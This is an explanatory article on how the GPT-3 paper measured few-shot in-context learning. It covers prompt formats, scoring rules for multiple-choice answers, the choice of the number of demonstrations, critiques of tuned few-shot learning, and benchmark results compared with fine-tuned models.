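# Few-shot in-context learning in the GPT-3 paper: task ability drawn out by the prompt

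## Language models and fine-tuning before GPT-3

In-context learning is improvement at a task that comes from the text given to a language model, called the prompt, with no change to the model itself. It is few-shot when the prompt includes several solved examples of the task, known as demonstrations. The term does not specify whether the model learns anything new from them. Most discussion of the subject goes back to May 2020, when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described OpenAI's model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and tested it on dozens of tasks in this way. The normal practice at the time was instead to retrain a model for each task.

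### Basic concepts

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris". The program generates text by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the end and repeating the calculation on the longer text.

The unit of prediction is the token, which is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one: "dog" might be one token and "unscrambling" three or four. English text averages about 0.7 words per token. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, start from the standard formula for the probability of a text of n tokens:

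p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Each factor is one next-token prediction, so a program that can make those predictions can assign a probability to any text.

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that turn the input into these probabilities. A formula that priced houses at 2,000 euros per square metre would have one weight, 2,000. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Training sets them through gradient updates. Suppose the training text continues with "Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 10%. The training program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have raised that probability, then shifts the weight a little in that direction. Next time the model might give 11%. The usual measure of error is the prediction loss, or log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the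 correct next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, 50% gives 0.7, and 100% gives 0.

Pre-training is the long first round of updates, on a large amount of ordinary text. The text needs no labels because it supplies the right answers itself. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. In the RTE benchmark, each item is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second.

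### One fine-tuned model per task

From 2018 to 2020, the standard method was to pre-train a model once and fine-tune it separately for each task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), from Google, set the pattern. It pre-trained a model of up to 340 million weights on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the tokens and training the model to fill them in. For each task, it then added a small output layer and updated all the weights on that task's labelled examples, which produced a separate model for every task. On GLUE, a collection of sentence-understanding tasks, the training sets ranged from 2,500 sentence pairs for RTE to 392,000 for MNLI. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors, and the main expense was labelling the examples.

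Under this practice, a model's ability at a task meant its score after fine-tuning. There was almost no other score to report, because the output layer did not exist until fine-tuning began. Without that layer, the pre-trained model could not label an example as "implies" or "does not imply".

Much of a fine-tuned model's performance came from pre-training. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and reached 86.5 F1. (F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.) A network of the same design without pre-training reached 14.9. But BERT needed about 40,000 SQuAD examples to come near its best score, which the researchers found surprisingly many for a model with so much pre-training. When they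 then trained the fine-tuned copy on a second task, its SQuAD score fell rapidly.

By early 2020, Google's T5 model scored close to people without special training on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, averaging 88.9% to their 89.8%. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, doubted that the comparison was fair, because the model had trained on many examples from the same source as the test items, quirks included, while the people had only their general command of the language.

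### Three complaints about fine-tuning

Brown and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting to avoid task-specific training. One is practical, because useful language tasks range from correcting grammar to critiquing a short story, and for many of them nobody has thousands of labelled examples or an easy way to collect them.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also argues that fine-tuning can lead a model to exploit spurious correlations, which are accidental regularities in a dataset that predict the right label but have no bearing on the task. It argues that a large model and a narrow training set make this worse, so a human-level score may exaggerate what the model can do. The experiments it cites support this fairly well.

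To build SNLI and MNLI, researchers paid workers to read a sentence and write one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. A quick way to write a contradiction is to add a negation. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. Because the classifier never saw the original sentences, it could not have gained this extra accuracy by judging whether one sentence followed from another.

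*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested whether BERT's high score on an argument task reflected comprehension. The model is given a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, and has to pick the assumption that connects the reason to the claim. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Its best run still scored 71% with the claim and the reason removed, because cue words such as "not" were often enough to identify the correct assumption. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct choice switched, so that the cues appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score dropped to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

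McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that BERT, once fine-tuned on MNLI, tended to judge that one sentence implied another whenever the first contained all the words of the second. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that relies on shared words will label it as implied. On pairs that swapped subject and object, BERT's accuracy was 0%. Yet the same version of BERT does well on grammatical tests that require telling subject from object, and adding suitable examples to the training set reduced the failures. McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the problem to MNLI, which contains few examples where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer. A score after fine-tuning could therefore understate what the weights supported as well as overstate it.

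Even when a dataset had no obvious shortcut, a model that scored well on it often did poorly on another dataset for the same task. Yogatama and colleagues trained a BERT model that scored 86.5 F1 on SQuAD but 35.6 on TriviaQA, another set of questions with accompanying documents. They described this as the difference between learning a task and learning a dataset.

The remaining objection to fine-tuning is that people need far fewer labelled examples. Someone asked to say whether a sentence describes something happy or something sad needs at most a couple of demonstrations. Linzen made a related point about pre-training, noting that a person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, while T5's training text contained about 130 billion. GPT-3 did not address this second problem, since it was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words. Brown and colleagues hoped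 instead to reduce the number of labelled examples needed for each task.

### What GPT-2 had shown

OpenAI had already tried doing without fine-tuning in GPT-2, announced in February 2019. The model was trained only to predict the next token, using 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. Radford and colleagues reasoned that such text contains many tasks that people have already carried out. For instance, a news story might quote a politician in French and then give the English, so predicting the English well amounts to translating. A large enough model might learn many tasks this way, and the right prompt would then draw them out. OpenAI reported getting its results "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

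To test summarisation, the researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", which usually comes before a summary), had GPT-2 generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. The output looked like a summary but often muddled details, such as how many cars were in a crash. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0 and its first three sentences scored 31.6, so GPT-2 barely did better than random selection. Without "TL;DR:", however, its score fell to 15.0. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the 6.4-point difference came from those few characters in the prompt.

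The other results were similarly mixed. On CoQA, a set of conversations about documents, GPT-2 scored 55 F1, compared with 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs, but some of GPT-2's answers suggested a crude rule, such as replying to any "who" question with a name from the document. For translation, the prompt already contained demonstrations, which were pairs of English and French sentences. GPT-2 scored 5 into French and 11.5 into English on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. The best system trained without translated sentence pairs scored 33.5 into English. On the factual questions of the Natural Questions benchmark, also with example pairs in the prompt, GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could look things up in documents.

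Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's zero-shot performance "far from use-able". A year later Brown and colleagues were also critical, citing its 4% on Natural Questions and noting that its 55 F1 on CoQA was by then more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned system. Encouragingly, results improved with model size. The full GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many of the Natural Questions correctly as its smallest version, which had 117 million weights.

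### GPT-3 and the bet on scale

GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2. The main change is that some layers relate each token only to nearby ones, which saves computation. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) complained that it offered little beyond GPT-2 except scale and a comparison of prompt settings. But keeping the design almost the same helps in a study of scale, because it leaves fewer other explanations for a change in the scores.

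Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion weights. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest, which was about ten times larger than any earlier model of its type. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the tokens came from a filtered scrape of the public web, 22% from an enlarged version of GPT-2's web pages, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia.

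All eight GPT-3 models have a context window of 2,048 tokens, twice GPT-2's. The window is the most text the model can process at once, roughly 1,400 English words, and it has to hold the demonstrations, the new question and the answer. If a demonstration takes d tokens and the new question with its answer takes q, the number of demonstrations, K, can be at most (2,048 − q)/d. K was typically 10 to 100. Short items such as single scrambled words left room for 100, but K was only 5 on QuAC, a benchmark with questions about a whole article, and more than 32 would not reliably fit on SuperGLUE. Fine-tuning has no such limit because the model learns from the examples by updating its weights and doesn't have to hold them all in the window at once. It can therefore use all 392,000 of MNLI's training pairs, which are far too many for a prompt of this size.

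The reason to expect more from GPT-3 than from GPT-2 came from work on prediction loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that, given enough data, the loss L falls smoothly with the number of weights N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. This gain is small but showed no sign of leveling off, and the formula gives a loss about 30% lower for GPT-3 than for GPT-2.

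Brown and colleagues wrote that adaptation through the prompt could plausibly show similarly strong gains with scale, because log loss correlates with scores on many tasks and doing a task from a prompt draws on skills that the weights absorbed in pre-training. They regarded this adaptation as a form of meta-learning, in which a model learns during training how to adapt later. However, the power law describes average loss over all the tokens of ordinary text, and a larger model could lower that average through better spelling or more facts and still gain no more from a demonstration than a small model does. Training models of eight sizes let them check this by giving every model the same tasks with and without demonstrations and comparing how much each one gained.

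## How the paper turned a task into a prompt and a score

Brown and colleagues tested all eight models in three settings. The settings differ only in the text of the prompt, and each model's weights stay as they were when pre-training ended.

In the zero-shot setting, the prompt consists of an instruction in ordinary language and the test item, with no demonstrations. The one-shot setting adds one demonstration. The few-shot setting allows as many as fit in the context window.

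The paper treats one-shot as its own category because people often receive tasks as a description and one example, as workers do on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Zero-shot can be unreasonably hard even for a person, since someone told to make a table of 200-metre world records wouldn't know which columns to include. Brown and colleagues thought one-shot, and in some cases zero-shot, gave the fairest comparison with people, although they emphasized their few-shot results most.

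The model keeps nothing from one test item to the next, so every prompt has to include the demonstrations. Any effect they have comes from the network's computation on that prompt.

### A prompt with zero, one and three demonstrations

To build a few-shot prompt, the researchers drew K examples at random from the task's training set and wrote out each one with its correct answer. They separated the examples with one or two line breaks, depending on the task, and put the test item last, without its answer. The model then continued the text.

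Translation from German shows the layout. The sentences here are invented, but the format is the one that Brown and colleagues list in their appendix. With one demonstration, the prompt is:

```
Der Hund schläft. = The dog is sleeping.
Das Wasser ist kalt. =
```

With three demonstrations, it is:

```
Der Hund schläft. = The dog is sleeping.
Wir essen um acht. = We eat at eight.
Sie liest ein Buch. = She is reading a book.
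Das Wasser ist kalt. =
```

A good continuation in both cases is "The water is cold." With no demonstrations, the equals sign would give the model very little to go on, so the zero-shot prompt has a different form:

```
Q: What is the English translation of Das Wasser ist kalt. A:
```

Neither of the first two prompts mentions German, English or translation. The paper defines a one-shot prompt as including both an instruction and a demonstration, but only some tasks had an instruction. The word puzzles, for instance, open with a request to unscramble the letters into a word. Each arithmetic test item is a question such as "What is 98 plus 45?", so the item itself states the task at every value of K.

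Some benchmarks needed exceptions. LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and StoryCloze (choosing the ending of a short story) have no labelled training set, so the demonstrations came from the development set, labelled items that researchers use to adjust a method before the final test. Winograd, a set of 273 puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, has no such divisions, so the demonstrations came from the same puzzles used for testing. On SuperGLUE, the program drew new demonstrations for every test item in six of the eight tasks and reused one random set in each of the other two.

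### Scoring multiple-choice answers

In a multiple-choice test, the program adds each option in turn to the end of the prompt and calculates the probability the model assigns to it. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. In most of these tasks the prompt doesn't list the options, so the model processes each option without the others in its input.

The probability of an option y after a prompt x, written P(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as for any other text. Each extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1, which puts long options at a disadvantage. For most tasks Brown and colleagues corrected for this by using the per-token likelihood, which averages the logarithm over the option's m tokens:

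score(y) = (1/m) × log P(y | x)

On three benchmarks they used another correction because it gave better results on the development set. These were ARC and OpenBookQA, which consist of science questions, and RACE, which comes from English exams. The score there is a ratio:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | answer context)

The answer context is the string "Answer:" or "A:" with no question before it. The denominator is therefore the option's probability without the question, and the ratio measures how much the question raises that probability.

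The choice of scoring rule can change which answer is selected. One ARC item is about which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands together, and the correct option is "dry palms". The probabilities below are invented, with each word treated as one token. The per-token column shows the average log probability converted back into a probability, which doesn't change the ranking.

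| Option | Probability after the question | Per-token likelihood | Probability after "Answer:" alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry palms | 0.0009 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 900 |
| wet palms | 0.0016 | 0.04 | 0.000004 | 400 |
| palms covered with oil | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.0000005 | 200 |

The three scores use the same model and the same probabilities, but each selects a different answer. The raw probability selects "wet palms". The per-token likelihood selects "palms covered with oil", because a longer phrase contains easily predicted words that raise its average (after "covered", the word "with" is almost certain). Only the ratio selects "dry palms".

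Real scores also vary a great deal with the scoring rule. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) tested the largest GPT-3 model zero-shot on OpenBookQA. The model answered 33.2% of questions correctly when scored by raw probability, 43.8% by per-token likelihood and 58.0% by a ratio much like the one above. Switching from per-token likelihood to the ratio added 14 points, more than the 8 points that Brown and colleagues gained on the same benchmark by adding 100 demonstrations.

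Holtzman and colleagues argue that different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a person could use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options, and leave little for the rarer phrase. Dividing the phrase's probability by how likely the phrase is without the question makes up for this.

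However, no rule scored highest on every benchmark. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, per-token likelihood scored 77.2% and the ratio 53.5%. On the easier ARC questions, raw probability did best. Holtzman and colleagues also pointed out that Brown and colleagues reported the ratio for just three datasets and didn't publish scores under both rules. But the GPT-3 paper's prompt listings give one rule per benchmark, apparently for every K, so the choice of rule probably affects the scores themselves more than the difference between zero-shot and few-shot.

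The Winograd tests avoid the problem by scoring the same words after each candidate answer. One item is about a woman who traded her sweater for a jacket. The program puts "the sweater" in one copy of the sentence and "the jacket" in the other, then compares how probable the ending "looks dowdy on her" is after each. Because the scored words are identical, their length and rarity can't favour either answer.

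Researchers still haven't settled on one rule. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, notes that a later large evaluation project also chose a default for each task, much as the GPT-3 team had. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) says the choice is somewhat arbitrary and changes how models rank, and recommends listing the options in the prompt instead. The model can then answer with just a letter, but *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out that this requires it to understand the multiple-choice format.

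### Scoring written answers

For tasks such as translation and factual questions, the model has to write the answer itself. Always taking the most probable next token can lead to a poor answer, because a probable first word may have only unlikely continuations. Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once (four in this case). At each step the program extends all four and keeps the four most probable results. A length penalty of 0.6 partly offsets the advantage that short answers have.

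The program then compares the answer with a reference, using F1, BLEU or an exact match, whichever is usual for the benchmark. An exact match can require a particular form. For a Natural Questions item about who played Tess in the television series *Touched by an Angel*, the appendix lists the actress's full birth name with her dates of birth and death, followed by her stage name, Della Reese. If that were the only accepted answer, "Della Reese" would count as wrong. Demonstrations can help with this kind of test by showing the form of the answers, even if they add no relevant facts.

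For yes-or-no and true-or-false tasks, the researchers replaced labels such as 0 and 1 with words such as "True" and "False", because those words appeared in the ordinary text the model was trained on. They sometimes scored these tasks as multiple choice and sometimes had the model write the label, as in Google's T5.

### Choosing K

More demonstrations usually helped, but not always. When a benchmark had separate development and test sets, Brown and colleagues tried a few values of K, the number of demonstrations, on the development set and ran the best one on the test set. K was 15 for LAMBADA, 50 for arithmetic, 64 for translation and only 7 for Winograd. Winograd items are short enough that dozens would have fit in the context window, so window size wasn't the only limit on K.

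Choosing K on development items doesn't by itself inflate the test score, because the test items played no part in the choice. But it does use labelled examples that are not included in K. A result at K = 15 may have depended on hundreds of development items used to choose that number. Only the few-shot setting benefited from this, because the zero-shot setting has no K to adjust.

### When the format changes along with K

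GPT-3 translated much better with 64 demonstrations than with none, but the two prompts also differ in wording and layout. The gap in scores is therefore harder to interpret, because it combines the effect of the examples with the effect of the format.

In the zero-shot LAMBADA test, the model gets a passage with its last word missing and continues it. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so the model gives some probability to words that would carry the sentence on. For the one-shot and few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues switched to a fill-in-the-blank format, with a gap at the end of the passage and an arrow pointing to the answer. Accuracy was 76% with no demonstrations, 73% with one and 86% with 15. They suggested that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. If so, the new format lowered accuracy at first and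 the additional examples more than made up for it, but the published scores don't separate the effect of the format from that of the examples.

One could also run the few-shot format at K = 0, but for translation the prompt would then be only a German sentence and an equals sign, which even a person might not understand. Brown and colleagues seem to have looked for a sensible prompt in each setting. This is reasonable for measuring how well the model can do in each one, but less so for isolating what the examples contribute.

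Format can also matter when the wording stays the same. In WiC, a SuperGLUE task, the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random "yes" and "no" answers would score about 50%, yet all eight models scored exactly 0% zero-shot. The appendix lists a single target answer for WiC rather than a set of options, so the models probably had to generate the answer and produced something other than "yes" or "no". With one demonstration, the largest model scored 48.6%, so it had apparently learned the answer format but nothing useful about word meanings.

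The SuperGLUE average rose from 58.2 to 68.9 between K = 0 and K = 1. WiC is one of eight equally weighted tasks, so its jump contributed about 6 of those 10.7 points.

Later work suggests that demonstrations help translation largely by showing the model what kind of text to produce. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) reports that corrupting the source sentences in the demonstrations did surprisingly little harm, while corrupting the translations could make the output much worse. Adding a signal about the expected output text to a zero-shot prompt made GPT-3's translations competitive with few-shot ones.

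### Labelled examples outside the prompt

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that few-shot research had overstated how well models learn from a few examples. Few-shot scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the order of the examples. If researchers choose the wording by testing it on a large labelled set, the method depends on all of those labels, however few appear in the prompt. Perez and colleagues called this tuned few-shot learning, and named GPT-3 as an example because its developers had tried different phrasings and values of K. In true few-shot learning, the few examples in the prompt would be the only labelled data researchers could use to make any choice.

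They tested how much this matters on LAMA, a benchmark of factual statements to complete, such as "The birthplace of Dante was". LAMA covers 41 kinds of fact, and they had about 12 prompt wordings for each. They tested nine models, from one with 82 million weights up to the largest GPT-3, and gave each five labelled examples.

The main method for choosing a wording was cross-validation. The program hides the answer to one of the five examples, uses the other four as demonstrations, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden answer. It repeats this for each example and picks the wording with the best average. A second method, based on minimum description length, predicts each example from only the ones before it.

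Neither method worked well. The wordings they chose scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best one, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. In about one case in 20, the chosen wording did around 40% worse than average. Using up to 40 examples didn't consistently improve the results, though Perez and colleagues could only afford to check this on models of up to 6.7 billion weights.

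Results were similar on three SuperGLUE tasks, each tried with only three or four prompt wordings, some taken from the GPT-3 paper. On CB, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3 had a 20% chance of being 15% less accurate than with an average wording.

These figures probably overstate the problem a little. Perez and colleagues picked the best wording by its accuracy on the test items and then reported that same accuracy. With about 120 items for each kind of fact, some wordings would have scored highest partly by luck.

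The criticism applies only in part to the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues drew their demonstrations at random, and their known adjustments were modest: a few values of K, the scoring rule on three benchmarks, and some rewording. On WiC they tried several phrasings, and none worked. SuperGLUE also provides a check, because its test answers are private and the team submitted its few-shot results to the benchmark's server. GPT-3 averaged 73.2 on the development data and 71.8 on the hidden test. CB accuracy was 6.5 points lower on the test, while the score on WSC, a pronoun task, was 5.1 points higher. Since the average fell by only 1.4 points, tuning is unlikely to have produced the result.

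The other half of the complaint is that someone with only 32 labelled examples and no development set might have chosen a worse prompt, and the hidden test can't settle that. Perez and colleagues recommended counting every labelled example that influenced any decision and comparing the few-shot result with ordinary training on the same number of examples. By that standard, the GPT-3 paper's values of K understate the labelled data behind each score, although it is hard to say by how much.

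Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that a method can work without a development set if it doesn't have to choose a single wording. Their method, PET, trains a separate copy of a model with each of several prompts, then trains a final classifier on the copies' combined judgements. It beat the best individual prompt and came close to non-expert human performance on 7 of 11 practical tasks that had no labelled development set. But PET changes the model's weights, so its success doesn't show that someone could choose a good prompt for an unchanged GPT-3 with so few labels.

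### The missing comparison with fine-tuning

Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 and left that for future work. The fine-tuned scores in their tables belong to other models, such as BERT and T5, which differ from GPT-3 in size, design and training text. GPT-3 is much larger than BERT, so when few-shot GPT-3 beats a fine-tuned BERT, the result can't show whether GPT-3 does better or worse with demonstrations in the prompt than it would with fine-tuning.

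*LoRA* (2021), which introduced a way to fine-tune large models with fewer resources, compares GPT-3's few-shot and fine-tuned scores on two tasks. On RTE, GPT-3 scored 69.0% few-shot and 85.4% after fine-tuning, but the first figure is from the hidden test set and the second from the development set. The GPT-3 paper reported 72.9% few-shot on the development set, so the like-for-like gap is about 12 points. On MNLI, which has three possible labels, GPT-3 scored 40.6% with six demonstrations and 89.5% after fine-tuning. Six is few even for a prompt, and more might have helped. Still, the same pre-trained model could do far better on both tasks than its few-shot scores suggested.

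## What demonstrations changed on standard benchmarks

Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3 on more than two dozen benchmarks. Demonstrations doubled or nearly tripled its score on some and made almost no difference on others. On LAMBADA, a single demonstration lowered the score. The table shows a selection of results alongside the best previously reported ones. Translation scores are in BLEU, CoQA and DROP scores are in F1, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

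| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Give the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | Answer short factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | Answer detailed factual questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
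| CoQA | Answer questions in a conversation about a passage | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| DROP | Answer questions about a passage that call for counting or arithmetic | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| French to English | Translate a sentence | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Romanian to English | Translate a sentence | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| Winogrande | Work out what an ambiguous word refers to, in items chosen to be hard for models | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
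| OpenBookQA | Choose the answer to a science question | 57.6 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| ARC Challenge | Choose the answer to a harder school science question | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation of a passage | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

Most figures in the last column come from models fine-tuned for the task, but the LAMBADA figure belongs to Turing-NLG, a general language model with 17 billion weights. For the three sets of factual questions, the best earlier system was RAG, which searches 21 million documents before it answers, while GPT-3 had to answer from its weights alone. A fairer comparison is with a version of T5 that was fine-tuned on each set of questions but also answered without looking anything up. It scored 60.5% on TriviaQA, 44.7% on WebQuestions and 36.6% on Natural Questions, so few-shot GPT-3 scored clearly higher on TriviaQA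 and lower on the other two. Brown and colleagues also suspected that 35.0 was not the best French-to-English result, since they did not know the translation literature well.

### Where demonstrations helped most

GPT-3's score on WebQuestions rose 27 points, the largest gain in the table. The demonstrations were 64 other questions with their answers, which would rarely contain the fact needed to answer a new question. GPT-3 must therefore have already stored many of these facts but failed to produce them in an acceptable form without examples. Brown and colleagues similarly suggested that the questions, or the style of their answers, may have been unlike GPT-3's training text, and that the demonstrations let it adapt.

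The benchmarks' scoring rules fit this explanation. For a TriviaQA question about the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, the paper's appendix lists more than a dozen acceptable answers, including "Duchamp", "Marcel du Champ" and "R. Mutt". Its WebQuestions example has only one. Demonstrations of the expected form can therefore correct more errors on WebQuestions, which is consistent with TriviaQA's smaller gain of 7 points. This evidence is indirect, because the paper doesn't break down the zero-shot errors to show how many were right answers in the wrong form.

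For Natural Questions, Brown and colleagues gave a second explanation besides the unfamiliar style. Many of the questions ask for very fine details from Wikipedia, which may be more than even 175 billion weights can store. That would explain why the score stayed well below the fine-tuned T5's even after doubling.

GPT-3's score for translation from Romanian nearly doubled with one demonstration, from 19.9 to 38.6, and the next 63 demonstrations added less than a point. Nobody could learn Romanian from one pair of sentences, so the ability came from pre-training. The smaller models provide even clearer evidence. Without demonstrations, the models with 1.3, 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion weights scored 3.2, 16.3, 8.3, 20.2 and 19.9. With one demonstration, they scored 26.3, 30.6, 33.2, 35.6 and 38.6. A model's command of Romanian presumably does not halve when it grows from 2.7 to 6.7 billion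 weights, so the uneven zero-shot scores probably reflect whether each model responded to that question format by translating.

Demonstrations did much less for translation out of English. The English-to-Romanian score rose from 14.1 to 20.6 with one example, but only to 21.0 with more. The best systems trained without translated sentence pairs scored about 35. GPT-3 seems to have lacked the skill itself. About 93% of the words in its training text were English, and Brown and colleagues also blamed its tokenizer, which they had reused from GPT-2 and was designed for English.

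On LAMBADA, the examples show the model that the answer is a single word. Earlier researchers had tried to enforce this by banning common words that tend to continue a sentence rather than end it. With few-shot prompts, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 78.1%, beating the much larger Turing-NLG.

### Flat results and harm from a single example

Demonstrations barely changed GPT-3's accuracy on several benchmarks. It scored 51.4% on ARC Challenge with no demonstrations and 51.5% with 50. HellaSwag moved by less than a point, and the original Winograd puzzles went from 88.3% to 88.6%. On the high-school questions in RACE, a set of English exams, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 46.8%. GPT-3 was already close to human performance on Winograd, so it had little room to improve there. Lack of room doesn't explain the small gains on ARC and RACE, where fine-tuned models scored 27 and 43 points higher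 than few-shot GPT-3.

In all four of these tests, the program compares fixed options, so GPT-3 could not lose marks for phrasing and demonstrations had one less way to improve its score. But Winogrande and OpenBookQA also use fixed options, and demonstrations raised the score on each by between 7 and 8 points. Demonstrations can therefore help with more than the form of the answer. Brown and colleagues called the results on commonsense questions mixed, and did not explain why scores rose on these two benchmarks but not on ARC.

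LAMBADA is the only benchmark where demonstrations clearly hurt the largest model. One demonstration lowered its score by 3.7 points and lowered the score of every other size too. The smallest model fell from 42.7% to 22.0% and was still at 22.0% with 15 demonstrations. The prompt had also switched to a fill-in-the-blank format, so the demonstration itself may not have caused the drops. The largest model's other drops after one demonstration are too small to interpret. Its score fell by 0.8 points on HellaSwag, by 1.0 on the middle-school part of RACE, and from 91% to 87% on COPA, a SuperGLUE task, which is a difference of four questions out of 100.

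### SuperGLUE

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned models most directly on SuperGLUE. With 32 demonstrations per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on the hidden test set, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT-Large and 89.0 for the best system.

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-3 few-shot | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
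| CB | Judge whether a statement follows from a text | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| RTE | Judge whether one sentence implies another | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC (F1) | Judge which answers to a question about a paragraph are correct | 75.4 | 70.0 | 88.2 |
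| ReCoRD (F1) | Fill in a missing name in a news passage | 91.1 | 72.0 | 93.3 |

GPT-3 narrowly beat BERT-Large with 32 examples per task in its prompts, while BERT-Large had trained on about 125,000 labelled examples. But GPT-3 has roughly 500 times as many weights, so the result is weak evidence about how prompting compares with fine-tuning.

On the development data, the first demonstration raised GPT-3's average score by 10.7 points, and the next 31 raised it by another 4.3. GPT-3 outscored BERT-Large with fewer than eight demonstrations per task. Going from one demonstration to eight improved GPT-3's score about as much as preliminary training on some 500,000 examples from two related datasets improved BERT's.

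Much of the gain from the first demonstration came from WiC's answer format. Leaving WiC out, the average of the other seven tasks is about 66.5 with no demonstrations, 71.8 with one and 75.8 with 32. The first example then adds 5 points and the other 31 add 4. (MultiRC contributes nothing to the first step, because the paper lists identical zero-shot and one-shot scores for it at every model size, which may be a slip.)

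GPT-3 scored 49.4% on WiC, no better than a coin toss, although people outside OpenAI later wrote prompts that did better. It also did badly on ANLI, a benchmark similar to MNLI whose items people wrote to make existing models fail. With 50 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on ANLI's three rounds, and only the third score is clearly above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The best fine-tuned systems scored 73.8%, 50.7% and 48.3%.

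WiC, ANLI, RTE and CB all involve comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might explain its weak results on them. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its representation of the first sentence cannot depend on the second. BERT processes both sentences together in both directions. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would have required a BERT-like model of GPT-3's size, which they left to future work.

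### The interaction with model size

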